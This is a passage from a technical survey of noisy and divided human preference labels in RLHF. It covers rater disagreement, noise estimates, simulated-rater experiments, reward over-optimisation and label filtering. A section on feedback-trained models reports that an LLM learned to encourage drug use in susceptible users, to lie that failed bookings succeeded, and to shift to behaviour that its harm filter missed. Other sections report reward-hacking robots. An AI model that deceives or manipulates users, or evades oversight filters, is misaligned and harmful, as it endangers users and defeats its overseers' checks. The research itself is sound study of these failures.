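| HH-RLHF sample | One rater, choosing and scoring | 12% | 0.50 |

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more than small ones.

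The percentages depend on the number of raters, because four people are more likely to split than two. Suppose all four raters of a pair mean to choose the same answer, but each independently slips 10% of the time. They would be unanimous on 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ = 66% of pairs and appear divided on the other 34%. MultiPref's 39% could therefore come from a modest slip rate, real differences in taste or both. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters strongly preferred opposite answers, which is harder to explain as hesitation between similarly good answers.

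The last row of the table gives a rough idea of how much disagreement slips could explain. If all the reversals between choosing and scoring were slips, the slip rate would be about 6% per judgement. Two raters who always wanted the same answer would then also contradict each other on 12% of pairs, compared with the 14% and 19% that Dsouza and Kovatchev observed. Most of the outright contradictions between these raters could therefore be slips rather than differences between people. But the two tasks may have led the same person to judge by different standards, in which case the reversals aren't slips.

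### Disagreement with a reference

Some published noise rates come from software rather than a second human rater. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports estimated noise ratios of 3.58% for HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, 38.97% for HH-RLHF, and 47.77% for SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes. These are the shares of labels flagged by the open-source tool Cleanlab, which flags a label when a classifier predicts a different one with enough confidence. The ratios may therefore include labels that are correct.

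A flag may mean that the classifier is wrong. A classifier that has learned nothing about what people want will contradict about half of all yes/no labels, however careful the raters were, and SHP's figure is close to that. The classifier's task may also have been nearly impossible. Pan and colleagues work with single answers labelled good or bad, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record only which of two answers was better. If the classifier saw each answer alone, it had to guess whether raters had preferred that answer to one it could not see. A poor answer preferred to a worse one would then be labelled good, and a fine answer passed over for a better one would be labelled bad, so both labels would look like errors even though the raters had made no mistake.

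The low figures aren't reliable error rates either. A classifier trained on labels from raters who like flattery learns to predict flattering choices, so it doesn't flag them as errors. In their experiments, Pan and colleagues split HelpSteer's original scores into high and low, treat the resulting labels as correct, and then deliberately flip some of them.

A simulated robot seems to offer a firmer reference for checking human choices, because the simulator calculates a reward for every movement. In the Adroit pen task, a robot hand manipulates a pen, and people compare recordings of its movements. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that 60% of the human choices in one dataset and 55% in another contradicted the reward, and they describe the labels as exceptionally noisy.

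If raters contradict the reward more than half the time, careless mistakes alone can't explain it, since choosing at random would produce a rate of only one half. In a sample of a hundred comparisons, chance would fairly often push the rate to 55%, but seldom to 60%. If the true rate is above one half, people were judging something that the reward doesn't measure or even penalises. They may, for instance, have preferred a steady grip to a pen that ended up nearer its target. The rate then measures how far the raters' standard differs from the reward's, and doesn't show which of the two the designers should want.

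### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 pairs from each dataset on which raters disagreed, and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of them then used the list to label 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
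| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One way of refusing or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or garbled content in an answer | 14% | 24% |

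One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. The first answer went through the considerations in 356 words, and the second said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user told the assistant to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other showed only the command prompt a server displays while waiting for a command. Both readings of the request are reasonable, and a rater who didn't write it can't know which one the user meant.

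Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' errors, with more than 75% influenced by factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests. The audit doesn't establish Xu and colleagues' inference that fewer than 25% are pure annotation errors, because its "errors" class covers mistakes in the answers and its list of causes has no entry for a rater's slip. The three researchers inferred the causes from the texts, and two answers nearly always differ in length, so a misclick could easily be classed as a disagreement about length. Applying the same list to pairs on which all raters agreed would be a useful control. If the answers in 40% of those pairs also differed noticeably in length, length would explain little about why raters split. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and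 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

### What reward models do with divided pairs

If raters split evenly, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on every vote should in theory give the two answers similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets and tested them on 500 new pairs from each. A HelpSteer2 model trained to predict average scores put the answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when they agreed on a tie. The gap was 1.22 on divided pairs and 1.34 on pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite answers. A policy trained on such rewards would learn to favour one side almost as strongly as if raters had agreed on a winner.

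They then tested whether a small gap at least helps identify the divided pairs. They measured the chance that a divided pair has a smaller gap than a pair on which raters agreed, so guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every individual vote. One difficulty is that a small gap can mean either that all the raters are indifferent or that half strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other.

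Reward models that predict a range of scores did better. One learned an average and a spread from all the votes, including how strong each preference was. It scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted raters' choices as well as ordinary models. Another, which predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. An earlier version of the method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, scored 0.55 and 0.57 and was worse at predicting choices. These results are modest, but they are better evidence of real differences than the list of causes. If every split came from mistakes unrelated to the answers, no model could predict from the text which pairs would divide people.

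On MultiPref, an AI judge with a widely used prompt named a winner about as often when raters were divided (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%), so its verdicts did not reveal the disagreement. When raters disagreed about whether the assistant should refuse a request, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

### Whether a choice reflects a preference at all

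Predicting how raters will split does not by itself show that any of them held a settled view. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should check whether raters hold settled views before combining their judgements. Survey research since the 1960s has found that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later.

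The paper sorts raters' responses into four kinds. In the first, a rater has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. In the second, the rater constructs a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, just as a treatment sounds better when described as having 90% survival rather than 10% mortality. In the third, measurement fails, for example because the rater misunderstands the task. Only the fourth is a genuine preference, which should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded, or when the answers are reordered.

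Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers, for repeated items. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical items, and in 136 of these (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The two answers were the same in only 65 of those 136 cases. In the rest, the requests were nearly the same but the answers were different, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently.

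In the remaining 44 cases, the request, the answer and the model all matched. One person had scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 cases to absent preferences, 14 to constructed ones, four to faulty measurement and one to a genuine but unsettled view. Because they had selected all 44 for inconsistency, the counts don't show how often people contradict themselves. The sorting also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They couldn't for the 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, so they classified them all as absent preferences, although a rater may have been scoring how the conversation was going.

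In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. To test the effect of wording, one researcher picked out three pairs of requests that seemed to ask for the same thing in different words, and 17% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average ratings of those two versions also differed by 15 points, so raters may have seen a difference that the researcher didn't.

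### The 13 points and the 18.6%

The paper's best-known claims rest on another measure. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

They then split the raters in half by ratio. The half with lower ratios rated requests as 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing one of two equal halves would move the overall average by half that gap, or about 6.6 points, but the abstract presents the full 13.19 points as the shift from filtering out inconsistent raters.

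The paper also reports that such filtering changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The researchers simulated verdicts by repeatedly drawing five raters and calling a request harmful if most rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed with the less consistent half. Some verdicts near the dividing line would change with any subset of raters, so a fair test would compare these counts with the count for a randomly chosen half.

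A high ratio may not indicate inconsistency, because the requests within a theme differ. For example, a strict rater might give five requests about cruelty to animals 100 each, while a lenient rater gives them 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100 according to how bad they are. Both give five harmless requests 0. The strict rater's ratio for cruelty is then zero and the lenient rater's is about a third, even if both would give exactly the same scores again. Strict raters also have less room to vary at the top of the scale, which alone could link low ratios with high harm ratings. In the paper's statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the remaining variance in the ratio, and differences between raters for only about a ninth. We would expect this if the ratio depended more on how varied a theme's requests are than on how reliable the rater is.

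Ghafouri and colleagues note that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, which counts against inattention, the simplest alternative explanation. They also accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably reflect stable preferences. Both of their datasets consist of scores for single items, which may be less stable than choices between two answers on the same screen.

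### Items, tasks and the rater's state

If some pairs are hard for everyone, developers could set them aside. Dsouza and Kovatchev looked for such pairs by comparing the items their raters disagreed on most in each of the two tasks. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give roughly 0.10 to 0.15. They conclude that disagreement depends more on how researchers set up the task than on the items.

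Random slips would produce much the same pattern, because they fall on different items each time. With two raters per item, the data can't separate a change of standard from random error. The study does show that the task affects the result, since raters didn't always choose the answer they scored higher. It found no sign that choosing gives more reliable data than scoring, though people often give this as a reason to collect comparisons.

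A rater's judgement may also change in the course of the work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that long shifts with distressing material alter what people reward, for instance by making instant emotional validation more attractive. In its model, each answer's reward depends on the rater's state s, and the data reflect the average choice over all the states that raters were in:

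$$\bar p(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma\big(r(A \mid s) - r(B \mid s)\big)\big]$$

Independent changes in raters' states act like random error, but if a whole workforce is under strain for months, the average rating shifts, and checks based on agreement miss the shift. Shared conditions also make a large dataset less informative than it looks. If the errors of 100 raters have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average is only as precise as that of about nine independent raters.

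This hypothesis has not yet been tested. Public datasets often include timestamps, but they don't reliably identify raters and seldom record what else the raters had read that day. The proposed pilot would therefore look for traces of strain in the answers of public models, although many other causes could produce the same style.

### Error, values or faulty measurement

The oldest view is that disagreement is error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) accepts this for disagreements caused by lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, which researchers can resolve by finding the mistake or improving the instructions. The view fits a question such as what a box of dog treats costs, because the sum has one right answer. But a developer who removes every minority vote, or filters out labels that look wrong, may discard the only correct label if just one rater did the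 sum.

Xu and colleagues hold that legitimate disagreement has value even if it doesn't help improve a model. They propose recruiting a representative sample of the population the model will serve and publishing each rater's choices. Where a system has to settle on one answer, they suggest recording the dissent, as courts do when judges disagree. This view is most persuasive for questions such as how blunt an assistant should be with a nervous beginner. But publishing the votes doesn't change the policy, because standard training still merges them into one ranking, in effect the Borda count. The published votes also include misclicks as well as sincere objections.

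Ghafouri and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the questions raters are asked. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they may disagree about an answer while wanting the same things from an assistant. Better instructions would help in that case, whereas building a separate model for each person would preserve the misunderstanding. They suggest asking each rater to repeat 5–8% of the items, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repetition would not catch someone who always reads "helpful" as "comforting", because their answers would be consistent. And a person who changes their mind about a hard moral question may be torn rather than careless, so dropping unstable answers would favour people with simple views.

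These positions predict different results when researchers go back to the raters. Suppose two people disagree about the dog-treat plan. If one of them chooses differently a week later, the first choice was a slip or had no firm preference behind it. If both stand by their choices, the researchers can ask what each meant by "better" and then show them the cost of postage. If they still disagree after that, they probably differ in values. Few released datasets allow such a follow-up, so much of the dispute is about evidence that nobody has collected.

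### From disagreement to a trained model

Developers who know what raters disagree about still can't tell how a model trained on the raters' choices will behave. If half the raters like headings and half dislike them, their votes could cancel out, whereas a 60:40 preference for responses that agree with the user can come to dominate the model's behaviour. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent judgements would improve a reward model.

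The scores of policies trained on the Adroit labels depended heavily on the training method. Three methods produced policies that scored 4.5, 70.2 and 76.3 on the reward when trained on the dataset in which 60% of choices contradicted it, and 14.4, 89.0 and 75.1 when trained on the one with 55%. Yang and colleagues' method, which scored 70.2 and 89.0, also learned from unlabelled recordings and partly imitated the movements in them, so its scores don't show how much the human choices contributed. To isolate the effect of those choices, researchers have to train the same model on the same pairs and change only the errors in the labels, which requires a dataset whose correct labels they already know.

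## Experiments with simulated raters: how much error training survives

A simulated rater chooses between behaviours according to a reference reward, which may be a robot simulator's formula or a large reward model. Experimenters reverse a known share of these choices, train a policy on the resulting dataset and score the policy with the same reward.

The experimenters therefore decide both what is true and what counts as a mistake. If the reference reward scores the charming answer about dog treats higher than the one that works out the postage, a rater who picks flattery is correct by definition, and a policy that flatters gets a high score. The design measures how well training recovers the reference reward from corrupted choices, but it can't show whether that reward was worth recovering.

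### Five imperfect teachers

Much of this work began with simulated robots. *B-Pref* (2021) tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, using simulated teachers that each departed from perfect judgement in one way. One teacher chose the wrong clip with a fixed probability. A second followed the Bradley–Terry model and so erred mostly on close pairs. A third gave more weight to the end of each clip, as a forgetful viewer might. A fourth refused to choose when both clips scored badly, and a fifth called a tie when the scores were close.

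Both algorithms often did poorly with the first two teachers, and label smoothing didn't help. But on a difficult four-legged walking task, teachers who skipped questions or declared ties were more useful than a perfect teacher who always named a winner. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) note in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that an error rate of 10% was enough to cause poor performance in that benchmark.

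Skipping questions can sometimes do harm. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tried four of the same teachers on other robot tasks, and the policies did far worse even with the teacher that only skipped. It trained on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas the agents in *B-Pref* kept asking about new behaviour as they learned. A fixed set with no comparisons between two bad clips may not train the reward model to score bad behaviour accurately.

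### The curve for language models

Gao and colleagues measured the same effect on text. Their policy was T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, and their reference reward was an 11-billion-parameter model they had trained on human choices. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. For each request, they sampled eight outputs from the starting model and paired them at random into four comparisons. They corrupted the reference reward's choices, trained with DPO at β = 0.5, and repeated each experiment five to ten times. They also used the reference reward to measure the trained policy's win rate against the starting model.

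When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. When 45% of the choices were wrong, the trained policy still beat the starting model more than half the time. At 50%, the choices carried no information, and training made the policy slightly worse than the starting model.

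The theory of random error predicts a curve of this shape, because flips shrink the better answer's lead while the scatter in the votes stays much the same. Performance holds up until the lead is too small to distinguish from the scatter. The error rate at which that happens depends on how much more data there is than clean training needs. On close pairs, a dataset twenty times larger than that minimum would become too small at an error rate of about 39%, so the thresholds of 30% and 40% needn't hold for other models and datasets.

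Later papers often cite this study as if the same increase in error always caused the same loss of performance. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the finding as a 30% loss of performance for a 10% increase in flips. The figure comes from Gao and colleagues, who write in their abstract that ten more points of error "can lead to" a 30-point drop. That describes the steepest part of the curve, so a developer who goes from 10% to 20% error should expect a much smaller loss.

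Gao and colleagues also found no significant difference between their three kinds of artificial error, and concluded that the rate of error matters rather than the type. However, all three kinds are scattered, and later experiments with other kinds suggest that the type does matter.

### Newer models and other tasks

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, flipped 5–30% of the labels in a dataset used to train Qwen2.5-1.5B. They compared each trained policy with one trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. Four existing variants of DPO won 47–52% of these comparisons when 5% of labels were flipped and 27–39% when 30% were. Two methods that try to filter out or reverse suspect labels stayed above 55%.

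The 27% win rate looks much worse than Gao and colleagues' result partly because the opponent was stronger. The starting model won only 5% of the time against the same DPO policy, so training with 30% of labels flipped still kept a good part of the benefit. The true error rate was probably also higher than 30%, because an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on a sample of unflipped pairs. If all of those labels were wrong, flipping 30% at random would bring the total error rate to 39%.

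The differences between methods are less certain than the overall decline. The test had only 80 questions, and one method scored ten points higher with 20% flips than with 10%. Cho and colleagues also trained DPO with three random seeds and compared the results with a single DPO run. The average win rate was 41%, with a standard deviation of eight points, even though both sides used the same method.

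Losses designed for noisy labels don't reliably beat the ordinary one. On two other datasets with 20–30% of labels flipped, Cho and colleagues compared several such methods with plain DPO trained on the same labels, using the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Three of them won 48–55% of the time, and a fourth, called rDPO, won only 40–48%. The name rDPO usually refers to Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO, but Cho and colleagues credit theirs to a paper about answer length, so the result may have little bearing on robust DPO. On a dataset of safety comparisons, *CompassDPO* (2026) found that robust and conservative DPO declined more slowly than plain DPO, though both still declined a lot at higher flip rates.

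*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model on Llama-3.1-8B, using graded preferences instead of simple choices. When the noise only shifted preferences along the scale, average accuracy on a standard test stayed between 81% and 85%, compared with 84% without noise. Random labels lowered accuracy more, but gradually. Accuracy fell least on safety questions and more on reasoning and difficult chat, where the better answer is presumably less obvious.

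Two papers reach opposite conclusions about a related case, in which a program rewards answers that match an answer key and some of the rewards are wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), most models did nearly as well with up to 30% wrong rewards as with none. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science at 70%, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, were already worse at 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses at 20–30% and no safe threshold. At 50%, none of the improved algorithms it tested gained more than two points on every benchmark.

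The disagreement is partly about how large a loss must be to matter. Also, learning from an answer key with a 70% error rate doesn't mean that training on human comparisons could work at that rate. A wrong label in a comparison always rewards the worse answer, while a wrong entry in an answer key often rewards nothing, because the model seldom produces that particular wrong number.

### Why accuracy hides the damage

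Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of new comparisons on which it picks the same answer as the rater. Accuracy barely falls when some of the training labels are swapped. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. With 10% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points, and with 30% it was still above 61%. The average gap in score between chosen and rejected answers shrank much sooner, halving at a swap rate of 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one.

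Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, which random flips mostly preserve. A policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

Wu also tested best-of-n, which uses only the order of the reward model's scores. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted reward model selected the answers it scored highest, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored those selections. The benefit of choosing among more answers shrank as corruption increased and vanished at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores for the selected answers kept rising with n at every level of corruption, but this isn't evidence that selection is working, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32, even if the scores are random.

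A reward model's scores can still follow a pattern when its training labels are random. As the share of swapped labels rose from zero to 50%, the point at which they carry no information, the correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Wu's reference was a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, so the experiment measures departures from ordinary training on that dataset, with whatever errors its raters made.

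*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports the same mismatch between accuracy and behaviour. As label noise increased, the win rates of two DPO variants fell, but the accuracy of one dropped only slightly and that of the other rose.

### Errors that depend on the behaviour

A person comparing two clips of a running robot is more likely to err when the clips look alike or when an important detail is hard to see. Li and colleagues built simulated teachers with these weaknesses and compared them with one that flipped choices at random. Each teacher made the wrong choice 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the time. The learner was RIME, an algorithm that looks for choices that are improbable under its reward model and discards or reverses them. The table gives the final return on two of the three main tasks, averaged over five runs.

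| Task | Choices the teacher gets wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Random pairs | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Half-cheetah | Pairs of similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Half-cheetah | Pairs the reward model is least sure about | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Half-cheetah | Similar and uncertain pairs | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |
| Walker | Random pairs | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
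| Walker | Pairs of similar clips | 777 | 658 | 517 | 360 |
| Walker | Pairs the reward model is least sure about | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |
| Walker | Similar and uncertain pairs | 762 | 660 | 369 | 170 |

On the half-cheetah, a simulated runner, a 40% error rate on uncertain pairs stopped learning almost completely, while the same rate of random errors left nearly half of the return achieved at 10%. RIME finds mistakes by comparing each choice with its own prediction, so it is unlikely to detect them where that prediction is uncertain. On the walker, however, errors on uncertain pairs often did less harm than random errors. Errors on pairs that differed greatly in the force the robot used also did less harm there, perhaps because RIME could identify them as a group.

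Eight kinds of behaviour-dependent error on three tasks gave 24 cases at each error rate. The return was lower than with random errors in 20 of these cases at the 10% rate, 11 at 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. Each case had five runs, and standard deviations often exceeded 100, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues then compared RIME with three algorithms that don't try to detect errors. RIME did not come first in 94% of cases on the half-cheetah, 63% on the walker and 56% on a four-legged robot. If the four algorithms were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so RIME was clearly at a disadvantage only on the half-cheetah, where it was sometimes the worst of the four. Li and colleagues nonetheless take the results as a sign that methods for removing noise don't carry over to such errors. SURF, which uses its own reward model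 to label extra pairs, often did worst, probably because this multiplied the teacher's mistakes.

Errors that depend on the behaviour can also do little harm. In one test, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters judged images of a cart balancing a pole and was wrong 46% of the time. The agent still learned, reaching a return of −201, while random flips at the same rate gave −2,237. Most of the mistakes were on images that looked nearly the same, so they hardly affected how the agent learned to keep the pole upright. Two larger judges, with error rates of 7% and 1%, gave lower returns than random flips, but Li and colleagues ran those tests only once.

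Two datasets can have the same average error rate but very different kinds of error. At 20%, every choice may have the same chance of being wrong, or raters may always get the same fifth of the pairs wrong. Collecting more votes on each pair can correct the first kind of error but only repeats the second. Several of Li and colleagues' teachers make the second kind. For example, their uncertainty-based teacher reverses every choice in the most uncertain part of each batch.

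This distinction may also explain an apparent conflict between Wu and Gao and colleagues. Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps. The smaller reward model then ranked 40% of pairs in the opposite order from its counterpart trained on clean labels, close to the 44% with completely random labels. Gao and colleagues' Bradley–Terry raters also made most of their mistakes on close pairs, but did no more harm than flips spread uniformly across pairs. Those raters were wrong at most half the time on any pair, whereas Wu's labels were always wrong on the targeted pairs.

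Constant reversal is only part of the explanation. When Wu instead reversed the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps, the reward model ranked only 23% of pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. This may be because other comparisons can correct a reversed judgement about an obvious pair, while fewer bear on the finer distinctions in close pairs. Raters who never work out the postage would misjudge every business plan like the dog-treat seller's, but the dataset's overall error rate could still look harmless if such plans were a small part of it.

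### Over-optimisation without any rater error

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the reference-reward design well known in 2022. A large reward model played the part of the human, smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the policy was optimised against the smaller ones. The learned score kept rising, while the reference score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, a simple formula fitted the reference score:

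$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), and further optimisation reduces quality. Larger reward models reached a higher peak.

AlpacaFarm, a simulator that Stanford researchers released in 2023, tested which simulated raters reproduce the rise and fall they had seen with human choices. A mixture of differently prompted language models, with a quarter of their choices flipped at random, reproduced it, but a single GPT-4 judge with consistent opinions did not. An experiment with one consistent AI judge can therefore make optimisation look safer than it would be with people.

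Over-optimisation can occur even without rater error. Tien and colleagues gave reward models 52,326 comparisons based on the true reward, and all the information needed to work out that reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
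|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The training algorithm did optimize the learned reward, which scored the failing policy above the successful one in all three tasks. In the feeding task, nearly all the clips showed the spoon approaching from in front of the patient's face. The reward model learned to give higher reward to a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which on those clips meant a closer spoon. The policy then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head, where the signed distance was negative. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun because fast movement had been weakly correlated with success.

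Hiding relevant information from the reward model made the problem worse. When it couldn't see the food, the feeding policy's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, although a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food either. Mistaken choices also did harm that the reward model's accuracy didn't reflect, as some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

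In recent work on two simulated walking tasks, Yang and colleagues found related failures. A reward learned from comparisons scored good and bad movements too close to the middle of the scale, and policies based on it earned much lower returns than policies based on the true reward. They call this over-optimisation, but they didn't track a policy as optimisation increased, so the reward may just have been a poor fit from the start.

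*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* gives a clearer example from language models trained without human choices. One reward was for answers that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts. Under prolonged training, this reward rose sharply and performance then dropped. When the reward was the model's confidence in its answer, training collapsed.

### Users whose approval can be won by manipulation

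In all these experiments, the rater's weaknesses stay the same whatever the policy does, but an assistant that talks to its raters can also influence them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. After each round of conversations, the policy learned from the ratings and then talked to new users.

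In each of the four kinds of conversation, some bad behaviour could earn approval. Users in a therapy-like chat wanted support for violence, theft or drug use. Others asked for a booking that failed with an error they couldn't see, sought advice about trying something harmful, or wanted the model to agree with their politics. The starting model behaved well in nearly all cases outside the advice setting. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had gone through, and left out the risks of harmful choices. The booking case resembles the hidden error messages in Lang and colleagues' theory, because users rewarded what they could see.

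Because not every user would reward encouragement to take drugs, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only some users did. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage them to take drugs, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result didn't rely on that clue.

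The other 98% offer little protection, because the optimal policy's answer to one request depends only on the rewards for that request. If a conversation shows which kind of user is speaking, other users' disapproval doesn't lower the reward for the harmful answer.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity largely did not detect the change. Scores were often the same as before training, and when 2% of users were susceptible there was no difference at all. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

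Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the failed booking and began to talk users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

The experiment depends heavily on its simulated users. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made these users reward bad advice, and they describe the advice setting, in which users had a good experience after a harmful choice, as unrealistic. They didn't test real users, partly because exposing people to such a model would be unethical. The results show that a model can learn during training to identify susceptible users when their messages reveal their susceptibility, but not how common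 such users are. Training over conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer contact makes manipulation worse. In the same year, Wen and colleagues found a less extreme version of the problem when a model trained by RLHF misled real people about factual and programming questions.

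## Experiments with simulated raters: cleaning labels and choosing questions

Corrected losses use only an overall error rate, so they treat every click alike. A developer who could tell which clicks were mistakes could discard or reverse those and trust the rest. Researchers test methods that attempt this on simulated raters. Simulated raters are also a cheap way to study how to reduce the number of labels needed by showing raters only the pairs the model would learn most from.

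### Filtering by confidence

Neural networks tend to learn patterns that hold across many examples before they memorise individual ones. So early in training, a reward model predicts most correct choices well and most mistaken ones badly. RIME, the algorithm that Li and colleagues tested on errors that depend on behaviour, uses this difference to clean choices about robot movements while the robot is still learning.

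Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, derive its cut-off from a simple bound. Suppose the reward model's loss on a correct choice never exceeds ρ. It then gives every correct choice a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the reverse. The loss on a mistaken choice is therefore at least

$$-\ln\left(1 - e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

At ρ = 0.1 this bound is 2.35, so the model gives a mistaken choice a probability of 9.5% or less. RIME calculates ρ from the choices it trusted in its last update and discards any choice whose loss exceeds roughly this bound plus a margin. The margin narrows over time. It starts wide because a robot that is still learning produces unfamiliar clips, and the model can give even correct choices about those a low probability. If the model gives a choice a probability below one in 1,000, RIME reverses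 it instead of discarding it.

A filter like this does harm if the reward model starts out wrong. RIME therefore first trains the reward model to reward unfamiliar situations, using the same signal that guides the robot's exploration before any feedback arrives.

The table shows results on four robot tasks when a simulated teacher reversed 30% of its choices at random. Results are returns for the walking tasks and percentages of successful attempts for the other two.

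| Training method | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Pressing a button | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Symmetric loss | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Dropping up to 30% of choices with the highest loss | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Label smoothing hardly helped, while the symmetric loss helped a lot on two tasks. Dropping the least probable choices was almost as good as RIME on four-legged walking and button pressing, where results also varied widely between runs. But this simpler filter had an advantage because the maximum share of choices it could drop matched the true error rate. With 30% errors, doubling the number of choices raised RIME's success rate at button pressing from 39% to 80%.

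Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME on mistakes made by people. Five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a simulated hopper being trained to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their choices contradicted a reward function written by experts. RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 choices and clearly outperformed the same algorithm without the filter.

### Two models that check each other

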